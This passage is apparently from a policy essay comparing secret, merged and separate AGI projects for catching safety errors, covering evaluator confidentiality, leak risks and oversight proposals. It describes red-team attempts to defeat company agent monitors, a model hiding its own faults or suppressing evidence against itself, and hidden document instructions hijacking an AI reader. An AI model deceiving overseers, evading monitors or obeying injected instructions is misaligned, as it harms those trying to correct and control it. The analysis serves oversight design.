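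Outside reviewers have continued to see material that the public cannot. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, another review that spring drew on a version with five passages withheld from the public and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. The public report on the Hugging Face attack opens by stating that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

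Such a statement is useful only if readers trust the reviewer. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. Its investigators stand by their findings, but admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their drafting and redaction decisions. A reviewer also can't vouch for the effect of leaving out material it hasn't seen. If a company never shows METR a failed test, METR can't report that the test is missing.

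### Compartments inside the evaluator

Companies have some reason to worry that information could leak through evaluators. In 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at the expense of METR, an evaluator, and others tried to reach its internal data through an exposed connection. METR (2026) describes both as near misses with limited consequences and says it has since spent more on security.

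METR protects its clients' secrets with its own need-to-know rules. Its policy, *How we protect confidential information* (2026), describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers who evaluate an unreleased model can see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even with people who know which model it is. The policy warns staff about calendar entries that reveal too much, badly soundproofed rooms, and confirming that METR does not have access to something. Under the October agreement with Anthropic, the six people with employee-like access also must not share what they learn with the rest of METR.

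An evaluator that works with several companies could spot errors that no single company would see. A strange result at one company might look like an accident until somebody finds the same result at another. METR has come close to this role. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. But METR's internal information barriers may keep the person who sees the first result from hearing about the second. The companies have also discussed barring anyone embedded at one of them from working at another at the same time, which would make it even harder to compare results.

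METR lets its staff share their techniques and tests more widely than clients' information, and it eventually publishes much of this work. In March 2026 it reported on a staff member's three-week attempt to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In October it reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with a colleague from Redwood. According to METR's *Updates*, both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's engineers could read the public account of Anthropic's weaknesses and look for the same ones in their own systems, but they could not learn from any details METR had to keep confidential.

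## Whether a single secret AGI project could still share what it knows

A secret AGI project could let its safety staff see more of the project's work than employees of competing companies can see of each other's work today. But it would probably also shut out most of the outside researchers who now test those companies' models. Whether merging the companies' work would help people find errors depends on which of these changes has the larger effect, and on who within the project can see which files.

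### A few dozen judges

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, argued against secrecy in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025). He predicts that the first AGI will by default stay secret for some months. He guesses that companies already take three to nine months to announce a new capability. An AGI project could stay secret for longer, because AI would do much of the research and fewer people would need to know. Its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government order to stop.

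Kokotajlo expects that in a secret AGI project, only a few dozen people would work on finding out whether the system was safe. An equally small group of company leaders and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because each one might leak information. He recalls that some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, but concluded from their calculations that the test was safe. He expects equally high-stakes arguments inside an AGI project, but with more speculation and fewer calculations, because there are no known laws of AI behaviour comparable to the laws of physics.

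He most fears a system that hides its own faults. The system would still let people notice and fix many alignment failures, but some failures would lead it to prevent this. He thinks a single failure of that kind could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than its makers.

Kokotajlo proposes a compromise in which the weights stay closed. The public would learn what the latest systems can do and could read the project's safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. At least 10,000 outside researchers could question every model in internal use, under monitoring. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into studying the models and checking the safety case.

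Openness is most valuable for catching errors that nearly everybody misses, because extra people add little when a small group would probably catch the error anyway. If each of 30 insiders has an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing an error, the group catches it 79 per cent of the time, and ten times as many people would make that almost certain. But if each person's chance is only 0.1 per cent, 30 people catch the error 3 per cent of the time, 300 catch it 26 per cent of the time, and 30,000 almost always catch it.

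Outside researchers would still be limited by what they could see. In the hypothetical example of the contaminated safety test, they would see a well-behaved model but have no training records to search. But if the project had published the test, one might notice that the model could complete the test's sentences from memory.

Kokotajlo concedes that hostile groups would learn some things sooner, but he thinks project leaders will exaggerate the harm. He argues that China will probably find out through spying anyway, and that safety arguments don't help anyone build AI faster. His argument is more convincing for sharing a list of capabilities than for sharing details of a model's architecture. Researchers interviewed for *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) generally believed that some single insights could let a rival train a leading model ten times more efficiently, and that one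 expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. A safety case that explains why a model cannot reason in secret might have to reveal an insight of this kind.

By 2026 Kokotajlo wanted to go further. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, he and five co-authors recommend that governments slow AI development and make all AI research public. A supplement, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, would still withhold the model weights, much of the training data and a little other sensitive information. Its rough guesses are that 67 per cent of algorithmic advances would leak to secret projects elsewhere under near-total openness, 47 per cent if researchers work behind a guarded boundary but can go home, and 14 per cent if they can neither leave nor communicate with anyone outside.

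The forecasters say they are not security experts. If their guesses are roughly right, an ordinary guarded project would lose nearly half its advances anyway, and opening it up would raise that share by another 20 percentage points. A government that wanted to do much better would have to confine its researchers, which would make them hard to recruit.

Near-total openness would also require the world's most valuable companies to give up their trade secrets. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee calls it "a very tall order" and expects something more limited, based on outside auditing.

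### One target or several

In their Forethought note on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson think that a merger would make the weights harder to steal but thieves more eager to try. Some readers replied that several projects are only as secure as the least careful of them. Suppose a thief has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights from a single project, and a one in three chance of stealing them from each of three separate companies. If the attempts are independent, the thief has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against the three companies. Each company would have to cut the thief's chance to 21 per cent for the three together to be as secure as the single project.

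The calculation treats all three thefts as equally bad, which is wrong if one company is far behind the others. Hadshar and Davidson also point out that the government could provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them.

Another objection is that a thief's motive depends on how capable a model is, whoever owns it, so a private company with an equally capable model would be just as tempting a target. But China would learn from a decision to merge the companies how much the United States expected from AGI, and so might start trying to steal the weights earlier.

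A larger staff also makes a leak more likely. If three companies with 200 people each became a project with 2,000, the chance of at least one leak a year would rise from 45 to 86 per cent, at the illustrative rate of 0.1 per cent per person per year. A project that grew this much would have a stronger reason to use compartments than the companies had.

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would leave fewer outsiders with the skill and the motive to expose malpractice. They worry especially about secret loyalties, which are hidden biases that make an AI system serve its developers or some other small group. Competing companies have reasons to examine each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Access rules inside a merged project can't replace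 this, because everyone who might complain works for the same leaders.

### Compared with companies that already keep secrets

Supporters of a merger can reasonably argue that need-to-know rules wouldn't ruin it, because separate companies already hide their architecture and failures from each other. Kokotajlo complained in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox that AI projects hoard secrets for competitive reasons. A compartmented project therefore only has to share more than several closed companies do, and it could do so without being close to fully open.

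Suppose three companies each have 300 technical staff, who can read all their own company's files and none of the others'. Each person has a 1 per cent chance of noticing an error if they can see both facts that reveal it. Somebody will catch the error 95 per cent of the time if both facts are in the same company, but nobody can if they are in different companies.

Now a government merges the companies and divides the staff so strictly that the two facts always end up in different compartments. It appoints 30 cross-compartment reviewers, each with a 5 per cent chance of noticing any given error, and together they catch 79 per cent of errors of either kind. Errors that used to lie within one company are now harder to catch, but those that lay between companies are much easier to catch. With these numbers, the merged project catches more errors overall if more than about 17 per cent of them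 lay between companies, though nobody knows the real share. Without the reviewers, the project would catch none of these errors and would do worse than the companies it replaced.

The example assumes that staff shared information openly within each company. If most of the companies already used something like OpenAI's tents, their staff would have caught fewer errors before the merger, and the merger would look better by comparison.

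Some useful information would almost certainly reach more people. Safety staff could compare failures across all the former companies, and an evaluator such as METR would no longer have to keep its work for different companies separate. The government could also brief the people building the AGI about spies. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, AI companies don't get regular intelligence about the threats they face, so an engineer may not know that her system is vulnerable to a method of attack officials have already seen.

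A merger might also weaken one motive for building models whose reasoning is hard to monitor. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* explains that each company now has a reason to research such models in case a competitor does so first. A single project would have no American competitor, although a race with China could create the same motive.

Outside researchers would lose the most. Suppose 10,000 of them can question a model, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing a particular flaw in its answers. Together they have a 63 per cent chance of finding it. With the 30 reviewers included, the chance is 92 per cent, and it falls to 79 per cent if the project shuts the outside researchers out. Shutting them out makes no difference for an error visible only in the training records.

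The project might also lose some insiders. A senior researcher at a leading American company told interviewers for *America's Superintelligence Project* that well over half of researchers at such companies were born abroad. Those who are not US citizens normally could not get a clearance.

Companies also publish documents that a secret project might not. For example, OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new rules in California and the European Union, but a state law probably could not bind a federal project. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the government's own AI testing centre had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has a budget of $10 million and no permanent leader, so its troubles are a poor guide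 to how a huge secret project would behave. But they are a reason not to assume that a government will publish what its testers find.

A merged project would share more than separate companies if it pooled their safety evidence, gave reviewers access to all of it and let outsiders test its models, but less if it split up teams that used to talk freely or withheld its models from outsiders. The companies could get some of the benefit without merging. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* considers letting rival companies audit each other, since each would be glad to report a competitor's recklessness. They would be less eager to report a problem that might lead to stricter rules for the whole industry.

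### What a government project's safeguards would catch

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how the US government could make a single AGI project safer, without taking a position on whether it should merge the companies. In her proposal, technical teams would have to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. For emergencies, she suggests a channel modelled on CRITIC, a system that US agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one.

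Compulsory reports would help most when managers withhold bad news. With them, Dick Cheney might have seen the pessimistic forecasts for the A-12 aircraft before he reassured Congress. They would not have helped at Oak Ridge, where nobody knew that water made the uranium more dangerous, so nobody could have reported it. They would not have helped at Chernobyl either, because these reports go up the hierarchy and the operators needed an explanation from above. In the invented example, reports would have failed because the evaluators themselves thought their model was getting safer.

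Hastings-Woodhouse's dissent channel is for people who already suspect something is wrong. A panel of three, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, would have to try to resolve the complaint as well as record it. A surrogate could present the case to keep the dissenter anonymous, and the dissenter could appeal. The A-12's cost analysts and the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch could have used such a channel. It would not have helped the forecasters and pilots in the hostage rescue, because neither group knew what the other lacked.

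Anonymity would be hard to preserve in a small compartment. If only six people know about a failed test, a complaint about it must have come from one of them. The law may not protect that person either. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the government office responsible for whistleblowers calls it "untested" whether their legal protection covers dissent channels. Contractors are protected if they disclose "a substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts still dispute the risk. After the 2026 elections, Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, saw signs that large majorities in Congress might support protecting AI whistleblowers. Congress would still have to decide how such a law applied to classified work.

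Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of the technical staff stop a training run by asking one designated person, though keeping it stopped would require more senior approval. The designated person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The power to stop a run would help someone who sees a danger but isn't allowed to explain it to colleagues in other compartments. She acknowledges that a saboteur could use it too.

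Congress would authorise a board of civilian experts, above the technical teams, to approve or forbid the training of larger models and new uses of them inside the project. Its members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors on the site. AI companies' safety advisers usually have less power. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, the company's leaders could reject their safety group's recommendations.

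Such a board could have helped the surveillance program by adding independent readers to its access list, and the hostage rescue by insisting on a written plan. But it would judge safety cases that the technical teams had prepared. If a contaminated test supported the safety case, the board would have the power to stop the model but no reason to do so. Even Groves, with authority over the whole Manhattan Project, had not kept up with the Navy's uranium work.

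Internal audit is the proposal closest to appointing reviewers who can see across compartments. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical staff. Inspectors general in US agencies can demand records and receive complaints from whistleblowers. An auditor could find the copied pages by searching the safety tests and the training data together, but might approve both teams' work if they only checked whether each team had followed its own procedures. Similarly, an auditor at Oak Ridge would have needed to know some physics as well as the Army's rules.

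She also suggests weekly meetings between the safety, audit and risk-monitoring teams. The hidden-profile experiments suggest that people at such meetings would mostly discuss what everyone already knew. The meetings would work better if the auditors had read the underlying files beforehand, but a project with thousands of experiments would produce far more files than a small team could read.

### AI systems that read everything

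AI systems could do much of that reading. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* describes a data centre where an outsider could ask an AI to search internal records and write a short report. No person could view the weights or the most sensitive data directly. A copy of everything that left the building would go into a public database, and a limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would slow down theft.

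At that speed, a two-terabyte file of weights (an invented size) would take 23 days to send out, even if the thief could use the whole connection. A ten-minute explanation, written down, is about ten kilobytes and would take a hundredth of a second. The limit therefore protects weights much better than ideas about architecture.

In a secret project, the AI would report to cross-compartment reviewers. It could compare every safety test with the training data, mostly by matching text. It could detect that two teams had described the same strange behaviour in different words. With more understanding, it might detect a misapplied figure like the one at Oak Ridge. With ten compartments, it could check all 45 pairs and all 120 groups of three without requesting access each time.

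In Li and colleagues' experiments, single agents with all the facts did far better than groups that divided the facts among their members. This gives some indirect support for using one reader. But those tasks involved a handful of relevant facts, whereas a real project would have millions of documents, most of them irrelevant to any given error.

People would still have to check the AI's findings and discard false alarms. Even a correct alarm can reveal a secret, since telling evaluators that their test is in the training data tells them something about that data. The project could send alarms only to reviewers, who would decide what each team needed to know.

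A worse problem is that the reader itself may be faulty. If it is a copy of the model under examination, it might hide evidence against that model, the kind of failure that most worries Kokotajlo. Even with no intention to deceive, a hundred copies would probably miss the same things, so the project should count them as closer to one reader than to a hundred. A model that another company had trained separately would be a better check, but after a merger there might be no such model, because a single project might build every new system from the same predecessor.

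Reviewers could test the reader by planting 50 known errors in different compartments. If it found 40, they could estimate that it catches about 80 per cent of errors of that kind. But a model that recognised the planted errors might search harder for them than for real ones, so people would also have to check some files without its help.

The reader would also bring together everything the compartments had separated. A thief who took over its account could ask it for the project's most valuable secrets. Someone with access to a single compartment could hide instructions in a document, telling the reader to copy other teams' files into its next report. In the earlier example with ten compartments, a reader with a 3 per cent yearly chance of being hijacked adds about as much risk as the 30 human reviewers. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected share of secrets lost in a year rises from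 9.5 to about 19 per cent.

Managers might also misuse the AI reader. Kokotajlo expects a project's security staff to want AI that can work out which employees are leaking. An engineer who knew that the same system was looking for both errors and disloyal colleagues might stop writing down her doubts, and the reader would lose some of its best evidence. The project could reduce these dangers by keeping the reader off the internet, preventing it from changing files, limiting the length of its reports and logging every question people asked it.

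### Who could see what

Model weights are the easiest case, because hardly anyone needs a copy. RAND, a research organisation, warned that protecting them will take heavy investment, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites its finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests encrypting the weights and dividing them among nine founding countries, so that at least six would have to agree to unlock them. Departments of a national project could divide a key in the same way. That would stop a single insider from stealing the weights, but the project has to unlock them whenever it runs the model, so it would still have to guard the computers the model runs on.

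Architecture is the hardest information to share safely. Evaluators need to see a design early enough to object to it, but anyone who understands it can take it out of the project in their memory. One solution is to show the design to very few evaluators. If three evaluators know it, and foreign interest in them raises each one's chance of leaking it to 1 per cent a year, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 3 per cent a year.

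The table gives one possible set of rules for a single project. It assumes that everyone listed has a clearance and reads the material on project computers that log their activity. Builders are the people who design and train the models.

| Information | Builders | Safety staff | Cross-compartment reviewers | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Can train and run models but not copy the weights, because training doesn't require a personal copy | Can run models and study their internal workings on project computers, because some tests need more than answers | Can run models only, because errors between teams appear in records and behaviour | Can run models, including versions without safeguards, because most tests need only the answers |
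| Architecture | Their own part and whatever connects to it, because a whole design is easy to remember and pass on | Anything that affects monitoring, because they must know whether a model can reason without writing it down | The whole design, because a change by one team can invalidate another team's test | The whole design for about three named people before training starts, because a later warning may come too late |
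| Training data | The data they work with, because they rarely need the full collection | Can search all of it, because copied tests make results unreliable | Can search and read all of it, because they have to compare it with other teams' work | Can run searches and read the matching passages, because they can check for copied tests without taking the collection |
| Logs | Their own systems' logs, except those from unpublished tests, which could get into the training data | All logs, because warning signs may appear in any team's work | All logs, because one team's log may explain another's result | Any logs they choose, because a selection by the project could leave out the most important ones |
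| Incident reports | All reports, without instructions for repeating an attack, because their own systems may have the same fault | Full reports, because they have to test whether the repair works | Full reports, because similar incidents may have a common cause | Full reports, with the right to say publicly whether cuts to the published version matter, because readers can't judge that themselves |
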